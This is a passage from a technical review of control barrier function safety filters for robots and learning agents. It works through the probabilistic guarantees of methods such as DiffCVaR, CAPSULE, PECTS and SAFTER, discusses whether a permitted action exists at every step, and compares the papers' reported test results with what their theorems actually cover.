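A 95% guarantee over 100 steps needs a β of 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.0005. If slips are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 cm, a CVaR filter at that β requires a margin of 3.55 standard deviations, compared with 2.06 at β = 0.05. The robot's speed limit one metre from the wall falls from 0.97 to 0.22 m/s, and the robot stops 0.89 m away.

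The bound is often far too pessimistic because it counts every violated inequality as a failure. At β = 0.05, the robot stops at 0.52 m, where a slip of more than 10 cm towards the wall violates the inequality. Slips that large happen in 2% of steps, but the robot would have to slip by ten standard deviations to hit the wall in a single step. Unless γ = 1, the inequality can be violated while the robot is still in the safe set.

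The bound also depends on how often the filter runs. If the filter runs every 0.05 s instead of every 0.1 s, a ten-second trip has 200 steps instead of 100, and the bound at β = 0.05 drops from 0.6% to 0.004%, although the robot may be no more likely to hit anything.

### The bound for DiffCVaR

Wang and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for DiffCVaR, in which the agent divides a risk budget among nearby obstacles. If the obstacles' risk levels add up to at most β at each step, the robot stays safe for K steps with probability at least (1 − β)^K. They do not calculate the bound for their own tests, so the calculation below is this report's, based on their settings.

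The budget was 0.5 and each step lasted 0.1 s. In the main comparison, a successful trip took 6.86 s on average, or about 69 steps. The bound is therefore 0.5^69, or about 2 × 10⁻²¹.

The paper also gives a tighter formula, which uses the actual probability of a negative margin when a Gaussian's CVaR is exactly zero. With the budget split equally, the probabilities for the three obstacles add up to about 20% per step, so the bound becomes 0.80^69, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷. If the ablation's travel time of 14.4 s is correct, the bound falls to about 10⁻¹⁴.

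The robot reached its goal in 97% of 500 test runs. This is consistent with the guaranteed minimum of one in five million but does not confirm it, because 500 failures would have been consistent with it too. Tests can only refute a guarantee if its minimum is high. If a method guaranteed at least a 95% chance of avoiding collisions and a fifth of 500 runs ended in collision, at least one of its assumptions would have to be false.

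The collision rate of 2.6% is about 0.04% per step, roughly one five-hundredth of the budget. Most steps were probably well inside the limit, and a robot that violates the inequality at one step can usually recover at the next. Both observations depend on the trained policy and the simulated crowd, which the proof does not use.

Wang and colleagues also give the formula for choosing β from a target. For a target of 95% over 69 steps, the total would have to be about 0.0007. If that total were divided equally among the Gaussian modes, each would need a margin of about 3.7 standard deviations instead of 1.50.

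Even with a smaller budget, the proof would not fully match the program. The proof adds up the risks of all observed obstacles, but the safety layer constrains only the nearest three of 20. The proof also assumes that a bound enforced at one sampling time holds until the next. Wang and colleagues say this is true for short enough steps if the margin exceeds a small positive amount with the required probability, but the constraint requires only a margin above zero. When the constraint binds exactly, no step is short enough unless the learned extra clearance makes up the difference.

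### Whether a permitted action exists

These calculations assume that the filter finds a permitted action at every step. Kim argues that many papers make this assumption without checking it. The CBF theorem applies only if every state in the safe set has an action that satisfies the inequality and is within the robot's real limits. Kim calls h a candidate until someone has shown that this condition holds. A guarantee based on a candidate assumes, without showing, that some controller can keep the robot safe.

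Kim's example is the double integrator, a mass whose input is its acceleration. Let p be its distance from a wall, v its velocity (negative when it moves towards the wall) and u_max the largest acceleration it can produce. The obvious candidate for a barrier function, h = p, does not work. Kim shows this by placing the mass at the wall, moving towards it at the speed of light. Since p = 0, the mass is in the supposed safe set, but no permitted input can keep it there.

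Braking at u_max from speed |v| takes a time of |v|/u_max and a distance of v²/(2u_max). A mass moving towards the wall can therefore stay safe only if

p ≥ v²/(2u_max)

If braking is limited to u_max = 2 m/s², a mass approaching at 2 m/s needs 1 m to stop, and a mass approaching at 3 m/s needs 2.25 m. A mass that is 1 m away and approaching at 3 m/s therefore cannot avoid a collision, even though the gap is still positive.

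The robot in the running example does not have this problem, because it sets its speed directly. Control engineers call such a machine driftless, meaning that it stays where it is when its input is zero. It can therefore always remain safe by standing still, provided that nothing else moves and its wheels do not slip. Robot arms are also driftless in models where a fast inner controller tracks the commanded joint speeds. Kim objects that papers state a theorem for general machines, test it on a driftless one, and present the absence of collisions as support for it.

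Kim demonstrates this in simulation with ten round obstacles and 100 trials per setting, comparing a CBF-QP controller with one that uses a naive rule. The naive rule only requires the predicted position to be clear of obstacles, one step ahead for driftless machines and two for the double integrator. Neither controller collided on a driftless point robot or a driftless three-joint arm. On a double integrator with a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s², the naive controller collided in 87–93% of trials.

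The CBF-QP did better on the double integrator, but only with cautious settings. The gain in the next table serves as α, so a higher gain lets the robot approach obstacles faster. Each cell lists the share of trials with a collision, then the share in which the quadratic program had no solution.

| Gain | Top speed 1 m/s | Top speed 3 m/s | Top speed 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
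| 3 | 0% / 0% | 33% / 4% | 30% / 5% |
| 4 | 17% / 0% | 68% / 4% | 60% / 8% |
| 5 | 50% / 1% | 82% / 2% | 74% / 7% |

Collisions far outnumbered unsolvable programs, so in most failed trials the solver kept returning actions until the robot hit something. A program that always has a solution is therefore not enough to guarantee safety. The theorem also needs an inequality that holds between control updates and a controller that varies smoothly enough with the state. Kim does not separate these possible causes of the collisions. Kim points out that the cautious settings could still be invalid despite their zeros in the table, whereas the collisions prove the other settings invalid for the tested conditions.

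Designers can sometimes repair a candidate barrier function that fails. They can shrink the safe set to the states from which the machine can still recover, lower the gain, or claim safety only below a certain speed. Numerical methods can compute the largest usable safe set for machines with few state variables, but designers mostly rely on heuristics and tuning for machines with more.

A driftless robot can't stay safe just by standing still when obstacles move, because an approaching obstacle still lowers h. A safety guarantee then needs an assumption about how fast obstacles move. This applies to the robot in *DiffCVaR*. *DiffCVaR*, of which Kim is the second author, builds its barriers from the distance to each obstacle without showing that a permitted action always exists, so by Kim's own standard they are candidates.

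### Slack and the next step's program

An optimisation problem is recursively feasible if solving it now guarantees that it will have a solution at every later step. Without this property, a filter can work normally for a hundred steps and then have no action to return.

Many designs avoid the gap by adding a slack variable ε to the constraint:

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now) − ε, with ε ≥ 0

The program now always has a solution, but the safety guarantee is weaker. If the slack ε never exceeds ε_max, a system that starts in the safe set keeps h above −ε_max/γ. With γ = 0.2 and up to 2 cm of slack per step, the robot may end up as much as 10 cm past the boundary. If the program penalises slack without capping it, there is no fixed limit on how far past the boundary the robot can go.

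DiffCVaR's proof does not cover the steps on which it uses slack, and these are the most dangerous ones. Wang and colleagues could at least have reported how often the slack ε was positive and how large it became, but they did not.

### Barriers built on a learned model

The arguments so far assume the machine's dynamics are known. In *CAPSULE*, Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026) learn them from data before the agent starts to practise, by training an ensemble of networks on a million recorded transitions. Each network predicts the change in state as a Gaussian with mean f(s) + g(s)a and standard deviation σ(s), where s is the state and a is the action. Because the mean is linear in the action, a quadratic program can still enforce the barrier if h is also linear.

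The filter averages f, g and σ over the ensemble and requires

h(s + f(s) + g(s)a − pσ(s)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(s) − ε

where p is the number of standard deviations for the chosen confidence level. The agent learns with TRPO, and an extra network imitates past corrections, as in the method of Cheng and colleagues. Narava and colleagues train the model in advance because earlier work found that learning one of this form during practice could make training unstable.

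The margin pσ accounts only for the average noise that the networks predict, although Narava and colleagues write that the ensemble captures total uncertainty. Suppose one network predicts a speed of 1.0 m/s and another 1.4 m/s, each with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s. The filter uses a mean of 1.2 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, so the margin leaves out the disagreement between the networks. That disagreement is the ensemble's main sign that the robot has left the region covered by its data.

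The margin can also have the wrong sign. Subtracting pσ from the predicted state is cautious only if h increases with the state. For a speed limit, the natural barrier is the limit minus the speed, which decreases as speed increases. Suppose the limit is 2 m/s, the predicted speed is 1.95 m/s, σ is 0.05 m/s and p is 2. Adding the margin gives a cautious estimate of 2.05 m/s, which is over the limit, but the printed formula subtracts it and gives 1.85 m/s, which is under the limit. If the code follows the formula with this barrier, the filter becomes more permissive as uncertainty grows.

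Narava and colleagues tested CAPSULE on three simulated robots, Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, in the SafeVelocity tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, where going faster earns more reward but exceeding a speed threshold counts as a violation. They ran five seeds of a million steps each and compared CAPSULE with three algorithms that limit expected cost, whose budgets they set to zero. CAPSULE had the fewest violations on all three robots. TRPO with a penalty multiplier earned more reward on Hopper and Walker but exceeded the threshold much more often.

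The results are reported as curves rather than counts, and they show fewer violations, but not the hard constraint satisfaction that the method aims for. CAPSULE also started with a million recorded transitions, so it learned from about twice as much data as the methods it was compared with. The comparison supports the filter as a practical way to reduce violations, but provides little evidence about its confidence level.

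### Bounding the chance of leaving the safe set

A guarantee can also cover a whole run without multiplying step probabilities. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019) directly analyzes how likely a noisy system is to leave a safe region within a fixed time. The analysis relies on processes whose expected value cannot rise, because such a process is unlikely ever to climb far above its starting point.

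For discrete steps, suppose that h is never larger than M and that its expected next value is at least (1 − γ) h(now). *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) builds a process of this kind from M − h and applies Ville's inequality, which bounds the chance that it ever exceeds a given level. In the simplest case, the result is

P(exit within K steps) ≤ 1 − (1 − γ)^K h₀/M

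where h₀ is the starting value. This needs no noise model beyond the condition on the mean, but it is weak. With γ = 0.05 and the best possible start, h₀ = M, the bound is 72% after 25 steps and 92% after 50.

*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) obtains a different bound from Freedman's inequality, which also uses the size of the noise. Let δ be the furthest that h can fall below its expected value in one step, and σ a limit on its standard deviation. Then

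P(exit within K steps) ≤ (s²/(r + s²))^(r + s²) × e^r, with r = (1 − γ)^K h₀/δ and s = σ√K/δ

*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) builds a learning agent around this result. Its method, PECTS, trains an ensemble of networks to predict the machine's next state and reward. Another network learns the barrier h from a simulated sensor that labels nearby states as safe or unsafe. At each step, the agent samples many action sequences, discards or repairs those that violate the barrier inequality in the learned model, and carries out the first action of the best sequence.

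The inequality limits the mean of h(next), not its tail. To avoid estimating that mean by sampling, Kaypak and colleagues limit how steep h can be. If h changes by at most L per unit of state, then

E[h(next)] ≥ h(predicted mean state) − L × (predicted standard deviation of the state)

and the agent uses the right-hand side. They set L = 1 and γ = 0.05.

The barrier's output always lies between −1 and 1, so δ = 2 is valid for any noise, but it is far larger than any fall likely to occur. In the car simulation by Kaypak and colleagues, the noise in h has a standard deviation of at most 0.0013 per step. They therefore prove a second theorem, which lets δ be a smaller cut-off and adds K times the chance that a fall exceeds it. The next table applies both theorems to the car at h = 0.1. Its values are calculated from the paper's formulas and noise settings, using the tighter noise term that the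 paper applies to both theorems.

| Steps | Time | Exit bound with δ = 2 | Exit bound with Gaussian tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 s | 91% | 0.09% |
| 50 | 1 s | 98% | 37% |
| 100 | 2 s | 99.9% | 99% |

The paper's plots follow this pattern. The older bound stays close to one for a whole episode. The new bound is near zero for 25 steps but rises for 40 and 50 steps when the car is close to an obstacle. This rise comes largely from the factor (1 − γ)^K. The constraint allows the mean of h to fall by 5% per step, so it can drop to 7.7% of its starting value after 50 steps. An episode of the same task lasts 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, and neither theorem gives a useful bound for a run of that length.

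Those bounds use the true noise, which the agent does not know. To account for model error, Kaypak and colleagues assume that the predicted mean state is off by at most ε₁ and that the model underestimates the state's standard deviation by at most ε₂. The true barrier condition then holds whenever the agent satisfies the learned one with a margin of at least L(ε₁ + ε₂). If ε₁ were 2 mm and ε₂ were 1 mm, the agent would need a margin of 0.003, while at h = 0.1 the constraint lets the mean fall by only 0.005 in a step. The training loss encourages a margin on recorded data, but the agent's constraint doesn't require one. The paper gives no values for ε₁ or ε₂. The theorem also requires the learned safe set to lie inside the true one.

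PECTS had no violations in 6,000 test episodes. The tests covered two tasks, following a circle and reaching a goal, on three simulated machines, and five trained policies ran 200 episodes each in each of the six settings. All four rival methods broke the constraint in at least one setting, and their shares of safe episodes in their worst settings ranged from 77% to 95%. One rival, a predictive controller with a learned safety classifier, was fully safe in five settings and earned more reward than PECTS in two of those.

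When PECTS finds no acceptable action sequence in five attempts, it drops the constraint and maximises the predicted barrier margin instead. This happened early in training but never in the final tests, which is evidence that the learned barrier was valid in the places the robot visited. For the double integrator, the designers had to build the form of the braking distance into the sensor, which enlarges the robot in proportion to the square of its approach speed, the same dependence as in Kim's v²/(2u_max).

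### A filter that checks for a way to stop

*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) addresses Kim's problem by testing whether the robot could still stop. Its filter starts from the current state and simulates a fixed backup manoeuvre in which the commanded speed decays to zero. It checks 20 moments over the next four seconds against each of 120 laser readings, for a total of 2,400 conditions. It also requires the manoeuvre to end in a set of states where the robot can safely remain. Cinun and Hu prove that the backup manoeuvre keeps their simplified model in this set.

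A smooth minimum combines these conditions with the current ones into a single number:

−(1/k) ln(e^(−k c₁) + e^(−k c₂) + …)

where the c's are the separate margins and k sets the sharpness. The result is never above the smallest margin, so if it is positive, every margin is. One inequality then replaces thousands, and a formula gives the nearest permitted action. A decision took 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 30.5 for a quadratic program that kept the conditions separate. The agent trains with soft actor-critic, and gradients pass through the filter.

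The theorem guarantees that the simplified model never leaves the safe set if it starts with a positive combined margin and the filter acts continuously. It still assumes that the combined inequality has a solution whenever the filter enforces it, so part of Kim's objection remains. Cinun and Hu acknowledge that the filter acts only ten times per second and checks the manoeuvre only at sampled moments. They also note that the theorem does not cover obstacles that the laser cannot see, moving obstacles missing from the model, sensor noise, or a robot that fails to follow its commands.

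The last of these matters at high speed. In the model, speed decays at a rate of 8 per second, so a robot moving at the maximum commanded speed of 2 m/s would stop within 25 cm. That requires an initial deceleration of 16 m/s², more than one and a half times gravity, which a walking robot cannot achieve on ordinary ground. In the simulated tests, the robot averaged about 0.4 m/s, which would require a more plausible 3.3 m/s².

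Cinun and Hu trained a simulated Unitree Go2 on five obstacle maps and tested it on three new maps that were progressively less similar to the training maps. They ran each method for 500 episodes per map. They then ran 30 trials on each of two real courses.

| Method | Small shift | Medium shift | Large shift | Real course 1 | Real course 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFTER | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
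| Same combined condition, with a solver | 99.4% | 75.0% | 67.4% | – | – |
| Filter on the current state only | 69.0% | 48.4% | 33.8% | 56.7% | 16.7% |
| *CBF-RL* | 61.2% | 46.2% | 31.0% | 63.3% | 0% |
| No safety method | 34.2% | 20.8% | 17.4% | 10.0% | 0% |

The two methods that check for a way to stop did far better than the others in simulation, so looking ahead clearly helped. On the first real course, SAFTER's lead over *CBF-RL* is three runs out of 30, which could be chance. With 22 successes in 30 trials, the true success rate on that course could plausibly be from 56% to 86%. On the second course, SAFTER's lead is 23 runs.

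On the map with the largest shift, 38.6% of SAFTER's runs ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the boundary wall with the filter on, so the theorem did not cover those runs. The terminal condition may be one reason. It requires every detected obstacle to lie outside an ellipse around the stopping point, with half-widths of 1.19 m and 0.99 m. The robot is only 31 cm wide, but the combined margin cannot be positive in a gap narrower than about two metres, so the theorem's starting condition fails there even if the robot has made no mistake.

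Cinun and Hu give stronger evidence in an ablation, where they trained a second agent with the same filter but replaced the filter's gradient with one that ignores the correction. The failure rate on the hardest map rose from 38.6% to 93.8%. If the theorem had applied, the filter would have kept the robot clear of obstacles whatever the agent had learned. Much of SAFTER's safety on that map came from the trained policy, which the theorem does not cover.
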